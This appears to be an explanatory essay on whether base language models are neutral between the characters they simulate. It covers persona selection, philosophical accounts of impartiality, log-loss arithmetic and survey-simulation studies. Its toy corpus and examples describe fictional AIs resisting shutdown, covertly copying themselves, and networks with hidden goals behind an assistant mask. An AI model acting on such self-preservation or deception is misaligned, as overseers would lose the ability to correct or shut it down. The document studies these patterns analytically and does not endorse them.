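# Base models and neutrality between characters: matching the training corpus is not the same as being impartial

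## What a base model is, and three meanings of "neutral"

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start with a base model and then train it further to behave as an assistant. Writers on AI often call base models neutral, reasoning that a program that only predicts text has no stake in which character it portrays. But "neutral" has more than one meaning here, and a base model can be neutral in one sense and not in another.

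### Tokens, training and characters

A language model processes text as tokens, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe such a model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far (w₁ to wₙ), which is called the context. To write a passage, a program repeatedly draws a token from this distribution and adds it to the context.

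The probabilities come from pretraining. The developer first assembles a corpus, the body of text on which the model trains, by selecting, filtering and weighting documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. The training program then goes through the corpus and adjusts the network to lower its log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers, human or AI ratings, or reinforcement learning (training by reward).

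A base model needs more than grammar to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs some procedure for multiplication, and to continue a story about people, it needs some model of them. In the paper's example, the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story in which Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he has been pursuing it himself. In the model's ending, David puts his own ambitions first and gives her a lukewarm reference. That ending is plausible only because it fits what Linda believes and what David wants. Speakers and characters like these, whose traits and values stay stable across a text, are called personas.

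A few words of context can change the persona, and the apparent beliefs change with it. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) gave GPT-3 (a version with some post-training) the start of a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the text introduced Pat as a physicist, the model continued with Pat correctly predicting that the two would fall at the same rate. When the text said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model continued with Pat expecting the bowling ball to land first, and the narrator then explained the mistake. Each prediction fits the text's description of Pat and is not the model's own opinion about falling bodies.

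### The simulator and its characters

The case for neutrality depends on this gap between a model and the personas it produces. Shanahan and colleagues call the base model, together with the sampling procedure and a user interface, a "simulator", and the characters it produces "simulacra". A simulacrum can seem to have beliefs and goals if the role-play is convincing enough, but in their account the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions". A chatbot therefore has no true voice that users could uncover by provoking it into making threats.

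Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an analogy for how a model plays characters. A human player picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot told to think of an object instead produces answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way. At any point the model has a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, and each further line narrows it. A model's persona prior is the set of probabilities it gives to different personas before the context has narrowed them down.

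To make the personas countable, Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A authors believe one set of propositions, B authors believe another, and O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network on them without author labels. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author and 36% fitted only an O author, all within three percentage points of each type's one-third share. The network also learned to distinguish the types. A simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy, and when Andreas set the initial state to the average for A articles, the network wrote as an A author 89% of the time.

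This network has no view about the toy world, since its articles contradict one another. It also has no bias towards A or B. But the even split in its output comes entirely from the even split in the committee. If eight authors in ten had been of type A, the same training would have pushed the network towards writing eight A articles in ten, and it still would have had no view.

A base model probably has no favourite characters, because pretraining does not reward having them. The text is already written, the model's predictions never become part of it, and the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model made villains win more often than they do in comparable stories in the corpus, its log loss would rise, and nothing else in training would offset the increase. Networks can still acquire habits that training did not reward, so this argument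 makes a lack of preference likely but does not prove it.

Shanahan and colleagues also say that the role a chatbot takes on depends largely on the characters in its training text, a point that people who cite them for neutrality tend to leave out. Science fiction is full of AI systems that attack humans to protect themselves, so a suitable prompt will lead the chatbot to play one. This is consistent with their claim that the simulator has no goals, because a simulator without goals can still produce a rogue AI as often as its corpus and context make one probable.

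### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues apply the idea to finished assistants. Their persona selection model consists of two claims. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its corpus. Post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, the character whose replies the model writes in a dialogue with a user. If both claims hold, a chatbot's behaviour follows largely from the Assistant's traits.

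Marks and colleagues describe competing views of how much of the behaviour the Assistant accounts for. At one extreme, the "masked shoggoth" view, named after an alien monster from horror fiction, holds that the network has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. It could therefore distort the character, as an actor could make Hamlet plead for higher actors' salaries. At the other extreme, the "operating system" view treats the network as "a neutral simulation engine" and the Assistant as a person inside the simulation. On this view, any goals belong to the Assistant, and the engine manipulates it no more than the laws of physics manipulate people. A middle position is that post-training might create a simple mechanism for switching between personas. For example, a company that trained for user engagement could end up with a model that changes persona until one keeps the user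 engaged, although no single persona has that aim.

Marks and colleagues do not decide between these views. They take the operating system view as the usual one for base models, and in a footnote they set aside the more extreme idea that even a base model is an agent using prediction for its own ends. One of their experiments is relevant, though. They wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks, flips a coin to choose between them and stops just before giving the result. In one version, heads meant a probability puzzle about dice and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The full experiment used 50 messages, pairing each of five tasks that Claude prefers with each of five that it avoids, in both orders. Across them, the post-trained model strongly favoured the outcome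 that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

Using both orders cancels out any habit writers may have of letting coins land heads. The result is decent evidence that this base model had no preference between these outcomes. It is weaker evidence about preferences in general, because the ten tasks came from a list of the Assistant's likes and dislikes, and a base model with some unrelated preference would have passed. Whether real training also instils preferences in the model itself is an open question. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that a readout fitted to the Assistant's preferences also predicts those of other personas. This is evidence of shared machinery, but it doesn't show that the model itself prefers anything.

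### Three properties and how to test them

People who call a base model neutral may have any of these properties in mind:

- Lack of preference: the model does not choose outputs in order to make one persona prevail.
- Corpus fidelity: the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its corpus, context by context.
- Impartiality: the treatment of persons or views meets a stated standard of fairness, one that is independent of how often each of them appears in the corpus.

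A consistent push towards one outcome that neither the corpus nor the context explains would be evidence against the claim that a base model lacks preferences. The claim would be doubtful if, for example, the model favoured the same kind of character in coin tosses, verdicts and battles across unrelated stories, and predicted less accurately as a result. The claim can be confirmed only gradually, through many varied tests that find no such push.

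Corpus fidelity is easy to check in Andreas's encyclopedia because we can count the authors. If B authors had written a third of the articles but accounted for only a tenth of the network's output, fidelity would have failed. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, most long contexts occur once or never, so there are no observed frequencies to compare with the model's probabilities. A practical substitute is to test the model's calibration on unseen text from the same sources. Of all the continuations to which it gives a probability of 20%, about a fifth should match the real text. A model can pass this test and still misrepresent public opinion, because the test compares it with the developer's corpus.

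Testers can't measure whether a model is impartial until someone has named a standard. If the standard is that a model should argue each side of a dispute equally well, they can ask for both cases and grade them. The same output may get the opposite result under a standard that gives each side space in proportion to its number of supporters.

### Gert's definition and an awkward result

Philosophers have found a similar looseness in "impartial". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised September 2026) separates a broad, formal sense from the moral one. In the formal sense, a choice is impartial if a particular consideration doesn't influence it. Such impartiality need not be moral. For example, a deranged killer who picks victims for their resemblance to a celebrity may be entirely impartial about their jobs and religions.

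The philosopher Bernard Gert gave the formal notion its standard definition, set out in the encyclopedia article *Impartiality* (Gert 2005). A claim of impartiality concerns an agent A, a group G and a respect R, which is the kind of action in question. A is impartial exactly when A's actions in respect R don't depend on which members of G stand to gain or lose by them. Gert's example is a baseball umpire who feels unappreciated and changes the size of the strike zone every three innings. If he pays no attention to which team gains, he is a bad umpire but completely impartial between the teams. Another umpire might be impartial between the teams but partial to pitchers over batters. A claim that someone is impartial is therefore incomplete unless it specifies R and G.

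Suppose A is a base model, and nine in ten of the letters about rent disputes in its corpus argue the landlord's side. Given the opening of such a letter and no clue about the writer, a model with perfect corpus fidelity will argue for the landlord with probability 0.9. The benefit to landlords doesn't influence this, since the model would argue for the tenant just as often if the proportions were reversed. With landlords and tenants as G and continuing letters as R, the model appears to satisfy Gert's definition. But it argues the tenant's side only one time in ten, just because fewer people wrote letters arguing that side.

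There are two objections to this result. First, Gert was writing about persons and their actions, so if a base model is not an agent, the definition doesn't apply to it and the model is neither impartial nor partial. Second, who benefits can be useful evidence for a predictor. If a story has established that a judge favours his relatives, a good model will give "acquitted" a higher probability when the accused is the judge's cousin. The model then fails Gert's test if R is the verdicts in the story, but passes if R is the promotion of one persona over another.

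The tenants do not get equal consideration on any of these readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that giving equal or adequate weight to everyone's claims goes well beyond the formal notion of impartiality. Its example is a parent who has promised an heirloom to one of two sons, then tosses a coin to decide who gets it. The coin toss is impartial but ignores the promise. Rebalancing the letters to half and half would not guarantee fairness either. The same entry distinguishes equal treatment from treatment as an equal. A court that gave every accused person a year in jail, guilty or innocent, would treat them equally but not as equals. Equal space would suit two sides with comparable claims, but much less so if one side were regularly breaking the law.

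Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, rejects part of Gert's account because some good rules require attention to who benefits, such as a rule that rewards more productive workers. His alternative fits base models better. He argues that applying a rule impartially means being guided only by the distinctions the rule makes relevant. He adds that someone can apply a code with perfect impartiality even if he campaigned for it because it favours his own group. A base model resembles an even-handed application of a single rule, "continue the text as it would continue in the corpus". Whether it is fair to use that rule with that corpus is a separate question, and the people who chose and weighted the documents are responsible for it, as are those who treat the output as an answer. They must also decide which group is to be treated impartially, such as the users, the people in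 the documents or those who have left little writing behind. Gert holds that there is no impartial way to make that choice.

Prediction training supports lack of preference and corpus fidelity, but it has no bearing on impartiality. Log loss does not reward a persona's success, and it penalises departures from the corpus's frequencies. It has no term for fairness between people or views, so a model could reach the lowest possible loss and be exactly as one-sided as the text it learned from.

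## A toy corpus of AI stories, with the arithmetic of log loss

A small invented corpus can show why prediction training pulls a model towards the proportions of its text. Suppose it contains 1,000 stories in which an AI system learns that its operators will shut it down. The stories are identical up to the point where the AI acts. In 600 of them it resists, in 300 it complies, and in 100 it does something else, such as asking for a day to finish its work. These numbers are round for convenience and are not an estimate of how often AI systems resist in real fiction.

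### The loss on one story

To keep the calculation short, we treat the outcome of each story as a single token. The log loss on a story, in bits, is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the model gave to the story's outcome. The loss is one bit when q is one half and two bits when q is one quarter.

The table compares a matching model, which gives each outcome a probability equal to its share of the corpus, with an even model, which gives each outcome a probability of one third.

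| Outcome | Stories | Matching model | Loss (bits) | Even model | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists | 600 | 60% | 0.737 | 33.3% | 1.585 |
| Complies | 300 | 30% | 1.737 | 33.3% | 1.585 |
| Something else | 100 | 10% | 3.322 | 33.3% | 1.585 |
| Average per story | | | 1.295 | | 1.585 |

The matching model's average loss is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.295 bits per story. The even model's is 1.585 bits, or 0.29 bits higher. The even model's total loss is about 219 bits lower on the 400 stories in which the AI doesn't resist, but about 509 bits higher on the 600 in which it does.

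Exaggerating the majority also raises the loss. A model that gave resistance 98% and the other two outcomes 1% each would average 2.675 bits, worse than the even model, because each of the 400 stories with one of those other outcomes would have a loss of 6.64 bits.

### Why matching the corpus gives the lowest loss

The same result holds for any set of outcomes. Let p(x) be the share of outcome x in the corpus and q(x) the model's probability for it. The expected log loss is

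L = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x).

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) splits this into two parts:

L = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The rearrangement is old, and *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* goes through it line by line. H(p) is the entropy of the corpus, the loss of a model that has every share exactly right. In the toy corpus it is 1.295 bits, and training can't lower it because it doesn't depend on the model. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the corpus to the model, the extra loss from using q when the true shares are p. For the even model it is 0.29 bits.

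The divergence is never negative. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, and the two are equal only at t = 1. Putting t = q(x)/p(x) gives

Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ [q(x) − p(x)] ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the outcomes in the corpus. The left-hand side is minus the divergence (in units of natural logarithms), so the divergence is zero or more, and it is zero only when q(x) = p(x) for every outcome. The lowest possible loss therefore belongs to the matching model and to no other.

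A real language model makes a separate prediction for each context, and the argument applies to each of them. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states the general result that a model minimizes the loss only by matching the corpus's own distribution over next words in every context that occurs in the corpus.

Training reaches this minimum by small corrections. The network computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is q − p, the model's probability minus the corpus's share. Saunshi and colleagues derive the same difference, carried through the network's word vectors. For the even model, the slopes are −0.267 for resistance, +0.033 for compliance and +0.233 for the third outcome. A training step moves each score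 against its slope, so it raises the score for resistance, lowers the score for compliance a little and lowers the third score more. If the model overshoots to 70% resistance, the slope for resistance turns positive and the next steps lower its score. The corrections stop only when the probabilities match the corpus.

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that minimising log loss on a dataset is equivalent to maximising the probability that the model gives to the whole dataset. Over 1,000 stories, a difference of 0.29 bits per story means that the matching model gives the full sequence of outcomes a probability about 10⁸⁷ times as high as the even model does.

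### Personas as parts of a mixture

In a real story the outcome depends on what sort of character the AI is, and the text may not say. Several research groups describe this with a mixture formula. If z ranges over the personas that might be speaking or acting, then

P(continuation | context) = Σ P(z | context) × P(continuation | context, z),

where the sum runs over all values of z. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) labels the two factors "infer latent" and "condition on the latent". The model's prediction combines a guess about who is speaking with a prediction of what each candidate would say next. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use the formula for human dialogue, with z standing for a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals. *PICLe* (2024) uses it with z as a persona type, in order to find example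 sentences that bring out a chosen persona.

Suppose half of the toy stories are about a self-preserving AI, which always resists. The other half are about a dutiful AI, which complies in 60% of its stories, resists in 20% because its crew would die without it, and does something else in 20%. After the shared opening, the probability of resistance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the probability of compliance is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the probability of the third outcome is 0.1. These probabilities match each outcome's share of the corpus. Resistance is twice as likely as compliance even though the two personas have equal prior probability.

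The same corpus can be divided into a mixture in more than one way. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) treats the components as the sources of the training text, or sorts them into a well-behaved and an ill-behaved group for a given behaviour. The weight of the ill-behaved group serves as the prior probability of bad behaviour. In the toy corpus, that group could be the stories about a self-preserving AI, with a weight of 0.5, or the stories in which the AI resists, with a weight of 0.6. Both choices predict 60% resistance. Because the formula holds for any such division, it does not imply that a network stores a list of personas. That claim needs separate evidence, such as Andreas's finding that a classifier could identify the author type from a network's internal state.

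### How a cue in the text changes the odds

The 60% figure applies only to the bare opening. Suppose some stories add a sentence in which the AI says it trusts its operators. The sentence appears in 5% of the stories where the AI resists (30 stories), 40% of those where it complies (120) and 10% of the rest (10). Of these 160 stories, 120 end in compliance, so a matching model gives compliance a probability of 75% after that sentence, and resistance falls to about 19%.

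This is Bayes' rule. Before the sentence, compliance is half as likely as resistance. The sentence is eight times as common in complying stories as in resisting ones, so after it compliance is four times as likely as resistance. The absence of the sentence is also informative, since the AI resists in 570 of the other 840 stories, or 68%.

Another cue of the same strength, independent of the first within each kind of story, would raise compliance to 95%. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. The proof assumes that each document in the corpus follows one hidden concept, that the model fits the corpus exactly, and that the prompt contains a series of examples. If the examples distinguish the right concept from its rivals clearly enough, the weight of every rival shrinks exponentially with the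 number of examples. The prior then hardly affects the prediction. It matters most when the context is short or vague.

### Copies, long texts and prolific authors

Suppose the developer's web crawler saved every resisting story twice. The corpus now contains 1,200 resisting stories, 300 complying ones and 100 others, and the matching model gives resistance a probability of 75%. Filtering out the copies would return this to 60%. Kang and colleagues note that a model trained to the ideal limit approaches the text of its corpus, and approaches what people in general write only if the corpus is representative. The corpus with copies isn't representative even of the toy authors, who wrote no additional stories.

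Length has a similar effect. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) writes the training objective, of which log loss is a special case, as a sum over the tokens of each text. A novel of 100,000 tokens therefore contributes a hundred times as many terms as a story of 1,000. Length doesn't change the toy model's prediction at the moment of decision, since each story has one such moment, but it affects everything else the model learns. If resisting stories average 3,000 tokens and all the others 1,000, then resisting stories make up 60% of the stories but 82% of the text from which the model learns how an AI talks, plans and treats people.

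The loss does not depend on how many authors wrote the stories. Six hundred pessimistic stories count the same whether one person or 600 people wrote them. A model that matches the corpus therefore reproduces each view's share of the text, which may differ greatly from its share among writers and even more from its share among the public.

### Sampling temperature

The program that draws tokens from the model can also change the proportions. Most such programs have a temperature setting T. They raise each probability to the power 1/T, then rescale the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the program squares them, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 78%, 20% and 2%. As T approaches zero, the probability that the AI resists approaches 100%.

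The sharper distribution fits the corpus less well, with an average loss of 1.47 bits on the toy stories, against 1.295 for the matching model. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, describe the same trade-off in practice. Lower temperatures, and related methods that cut off unlikely tokens, make long passages more coherent but reduce diversity and raise log loss on human text. A user who samples at a low temperature and sees only rebellious AIs has therefore learned which outcome is most probable, but not how much of the corpus it accounts for.

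Lowering the temperature can also make a less common outcome more likely. Suppose the first word of each outcome names the AI's action, and the 600 resisting stories are split equally between "refuses", "fights" and "hides". All 300 complying stories have "agrees", and the last 100 have "waits". The matching model gives the three words for resistance 20% each. At T = 0.5 their combined share drops from 60% to 55%, while "agrees" rises from 30% to 41%. Near T = 0 the program picks "agrees" every time, although the AI resists in most of the stories, because low temperature favours the most common single token, whatever group of outcomes it belongs to.

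Applying the temperature to the probabilities of whole texts is different from applying it token by token. Cao and colleagues call the whole-text version intractable because it would require a sum over every possible text.

High temperatures have the opposite effect and make probabilities more equal. But they do this for every token in the vocabulary, including the tens of thousands that make no sense in the story, so the output turns to nonsense long before the personas become equally likely.

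### Equal weight for every persona is not well defined

If a model gave every persona the same weight instead of following the 60/30/10 split, the result would depend on how the outcomes were categorized, even if the stories stayed the same. With the three outcomes in the table, resistance would get one third. But some AIs resist openly by refusing, and others resist covertly by pretending to agree while they copy themselves to another computer. Counting these separately makes four outcomes and gives resistance one half in total. Splitting compliance into willing and reluctant would then bring resistance down to two fifths.

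Corpus shares don't have this problem. If 400 of the resisting AIs act openly and 200 covertly, a model that matches the corpus gives the two forms 40% and 20%, which still add up to 60%.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran into the same difficulty. He trained small networks from scratch on maths problems with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, then tested for a preference for truth by comparing a network's loss on a correct solution with its loss on an incorrect one. When all the errors of a given type followed one false rule, the correct solution had the lower loss in 47% of pairs. When the errors followed either of two false rules, chosen at random for each problem, the figure rose to 79%. It rose because the second rule split the probability of the incorrect solutions between two alternatives, which made each one less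 probable. When he added up the probability of all the incorrect solutions, the correct one's share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. An earlier version of the paper had used the increase as a central argument for a preference for truth, which Krestnikov withdrew.

Comparing one kind of AI character with another can lead to the same mistake. If the stories about hostile AIs describe a dozen distinct types and the stories about helpful AIs all describe one, the helpful type could easily be more common than any single hostile type, even though most of the AIs in the corpus are hostile.

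Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer one list, as when a court case has two parties, but that reason doesn't come from the corpus or the loss. Equal weighting also has to stop at some point within a story. If the AI has already locked out its operators and disabled the off switch, the corpus may show further resistance in 99% of cases. A model that weights the options equally would still give further resistance a probability of one third. Its average log loss at that point would be about 1.5 bits higher than that of a model that matches the corpus, and its characters would keep changing their minds for no reason.

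### Where real models depart from the optimum

The derivation identifies the best possible model, and real training falls short of it. Saunshi and colleagues mention three obstacles: limited data, limits on what the network can represent, and imperfect optimisation. Base models still come fairly close to human text. Kang and colleagues found that they had about the same loss on human dialogue as on their own output. The remaining errors follow some patterns.

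When a network can't represent the corpus's distribution exactly, training with log loss leaves its predictions too spread out rather than overconfident. Zucchet and Linderman prove that, at an optimum of the loss, the model's average entropy exceeds the corpus's by exactly the divergence that remains. One consequence is that the model's entropy equals its loss on the training data, which they confirmed in OLMo 2 and Pythia, two open families of models. The even model in the toy example satisfies the same equation, since its entropy is 1.585 bits, or 1.295 + 0.29. A network that had learned only that three outcomes are possible would also split its probability evenly, so an even split in a weak model's output may reflect poor learning rather than fairness. Weak models also give some probability to continuations that no text in the corpus contains.

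Networks may also learn some patterns more readily than others that are equally frequent. In Krestnikov's main experiment, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, so a model that matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the time. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the networks gave it 43.5% to 48.8% of the time, and about half of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when the solutions were the same length. When the errors were random, the largest network, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59% of the time. The evidence is limited, since this is a single-author preprint about small networks and arithmetic, and in one further test a consistent false rule did lose some of its share. If the pattern carries over to fiction, a type of AI character that behaves the same way across stories would keep its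 full share, while erratic portrayals would lose some of theirs.

Users can't always correct the proportions by writing the desired odds into the prompt, for example by having the AI toss a coin. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested models on sentences such as one about a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. GPT-4o, a post-trained OpenAI model, gave red a probability of 99.7% instead of about 50%. Of the other models, some favoured the colour mentioned first and others the colour mentioned second. Base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours combined. They also tended to do worse when one of the two numbers was much more common than the other in a large sample of web text. These results are not direct evidence against corpus fidelity, because people who write about marbles don't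 pick the colour by a fair draw, so a model that copied their habits would also miss the stated odds.

Errors also build up over a long passage. During training the model predicts from real text, but during generation it predicts from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Cao and colleagues compared the entropy of generated text with the loss on human text in models of up to about 70 billion parameters. The entropy per token of generated text kept rising through the passage, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. For ordinary prose, larger models were hardly better than small ones. At the rate of improvement they measured, cutting the error to a tenth would take roughly ten billion times as much data. A model could begin 60% of its stories with a resisting AI and still drift away from anything in the corpus a few pages later.

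The optimality result also has a gap that more data of the same kind would not close. The total loss weights each context by how often it occurs, so predictions in a context that never occurs have no effect on it. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) tested this with an artificial language in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. They gave their network openings that break the rules, such as "abaa", and in 43.7% of cases it completed the string so that the numbers of a's and b's still matched. Two other networks, which had extra training for or against this habit, behaved very differently on the same openings, although all three had the same minimal loss on ordinary strings.

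Errors in rare contexts also add very little to the average loss. If a situation occurs in one story in a million, a model that gives the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about 10 bits on that story, which adds 0.00001 bits to the average.

The toy corpus contains only fiction that begins in one particular way, so it has no maintenance notice from a real company telling a real system that it will go offline on Friday. A network trained on the corpus would still continue such a notice if given one. It might treat the notice like another shutdown story, with resistance at 60%, or it might not, depending on how it generalises from the text it has seen. Its log loss on the corpus would be the same either way.

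## Base models standing in for people in surveys and conversations

Social scientists sometimes use language models in place of survey respondents, and chatbot developers sometimes use them as simulated users to test their systems. For these purposes a model should reproduce the full range of what people write, including vague, stubborn and off-topic replies, so the researchers want corpus fidelity. But this gives them a realistic population only if the corpus resembles the people they want to simulate.

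### Simulated speakers

Most simulations of this kind instruct a post-trained model to play a certain person. Kang and colleagues argue that a base model is better, because post-training teaches a model to write in one consistent voice. To test this, they compared base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with their post-trained versions. They list seven pairs and report full results for six.

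Kang and colleagues had models write a person's next turn in conversations from five collections. Reddit contains discussion threads, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat contain people's conversations with chatbots, and MultiWOZ and DialOp contain conversations in which people carry out an assigned task, such as booking a restaurant or planning a day out. The researchers took between 306 and 1,024 contexts from each collection and generated eight continuations per context. The base models received only the conversation so far, while the post-trained models also received an instruction to continue it as the user. The comparison therefore reflects differences in prompts as well as training.

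One test compares how well a model predicts human replies with how well it predicts its own. If the model has learned the distribution of human replies, it should predict both about equally well, since both would be draws from the same distribution. Kang and colleagues report the results as perplexity, which is e raised to the average natural-log loss per token. A perplexity of 13 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. On Reddit, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 12.9 on human replies and 16.5 on its own, while the post-trained version had 32.2 on human replies and 2.8 on its own.

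Kang and colleagues call the base models' results near-parity, which describes the Reddit figures reasonably well. But on the two sets of chatbot logs, the base models' perplexity was 1.4 to 2.5 times as high on their own text as on human text. The training corpora may have included some of these public conversations, which would have made the human replies easier to predict.

The other main test uses MAUVE, a score that compares two whole collections of text. A separate model converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a clustering program sorts the replies into groups. The score measures how similarly the human and model replies are spread over the groups. A model loses points for leaving out kinds of reply that people write and for producing kinds that people rarely write, so it can't score well by repeating one typical reply. A score of 1 means the two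 collections are indistinguishable. The table gives the range of scores over the six pairs.

| Collection | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 |
| WildChat | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 |
| DialOp | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 |

The base model had the higher score in 28 of the 30 comparisons, and both exceptions were Qwen2.5 models on MultiWOZ. However, the 0.95 to 0.97 range that Kang and colleagues highlight applies only to Reddit and the chatbot logs, and one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored well below it on the logs. All the base models were much further from human replies in the task conversations.

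One DialOp conversation shows how a post-trained model can go wrong when standing in for a person. The simulated person has a private list of wishes for a day out, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other speaker opens by asking how they are. The human participant and the base model both answered only that they were fine. The post-trained model said it was fine and then immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, post-trained models expressed three to seven times as many of the listed wishes per turn as base models or people did. Part of that gap was because the post-trained models copied the list's wording, which made the wishes easier to count.

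The base models' replies were also more varied. Eight replies to the same Reddit context amounted to between 6.2 and 6.5 replies with distinct meanings for base models, and between 3.3 and 5.1 for post-trained models.

Kang and colleagues admit several faults in base models. Some replies don't belong in the conversation, and over a long context the replies can drift from the speaker's goal. To fix this, they had a post-trained model choose among several base-model replies without rewriting them. On MultiWOZ this raised the MAUVE score from 0.67 to 0.87 with one base model but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.40 with another. Simulated people also tend to know too much. Models train on Wikipedia and many books, and they make typical human mistakes less often than people do, which makes it harder to simulate a struggling pupil. A corpus also records what people say they did or plan to do, which may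 differ from what they actually do.

More fundamentally, the argument for base models depends on a representative corpus. Kang and colleagues describe pretraining corpora as poorly characterized and say that the resulting models reflect the demographics of the web, but they don't establish which groups have too much or too little weight. Their experiments can't show this, because they compare models with people who post on Reddit, use chatbots or take part in dialogue studies. Opinion surveys are a better test, since pollsters choose and weight their respondents to represent a defined population.

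### Comparing models with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public. They gave each model 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. For each question, they read off the probabilities of the lettered options, rescaled them to add up to one, and compared this distribution with the answers of all respondents and of 60 demographic groups. The models are now several generations old, but later studies have followed a similar method.

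Most of the questions have ordered answers, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all", so the comparison had to treat a near miss as better than a complete miss. For a question with N options, the score is

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement along the scale that would turn one distribution into the other. Suppose there are four options and everyone in a group chooses "a great deal". A model that always chooses the next option has W = 1 and an alignment of 2/3. A model that always chooses "not at all" has W = 3 and an alignment of 0. Santurkar and colleagues averaged the scores over all the questions.

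The base models had similar profiles, closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the profiles were similar because all the models had trained on snapshots of the internet and so imitated a similar pool of writers. OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income people. The table compares the base model davinci with text-davinci-003, a post-trained OpenAI model.

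| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

Post-training changed which groups the model was closest to, but it also moved it further from every group in the table, including liberals. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, so it gave roughly the most common liberal answer and did not reflect the views of liberals who disagree.

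Even the base models represented the public poorly. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general population than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change. All of them matched poorly with people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. Telling a model which group to answer for usually improved the match a little, but models still matched some groups better than others.

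The base models' profile could come from spreading probability evenly over the options, rather than from the make-up of the internet. A model that does this will score better with groups whose members disagree among themselves, even if it has learned nothing about those groups. To rule this out, a study needs to compare each model with a baseline that gives every option the same probability.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on 59 Pew questions about the economy. It did this for the US public as a whole and for six groups, including Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes. The models answered in their own words, as if in an interview, and a separate language model matched each answer to one of the survey's options. Because the models never saw the options, they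 couldn't favour an answer for its letter or its place in the list.

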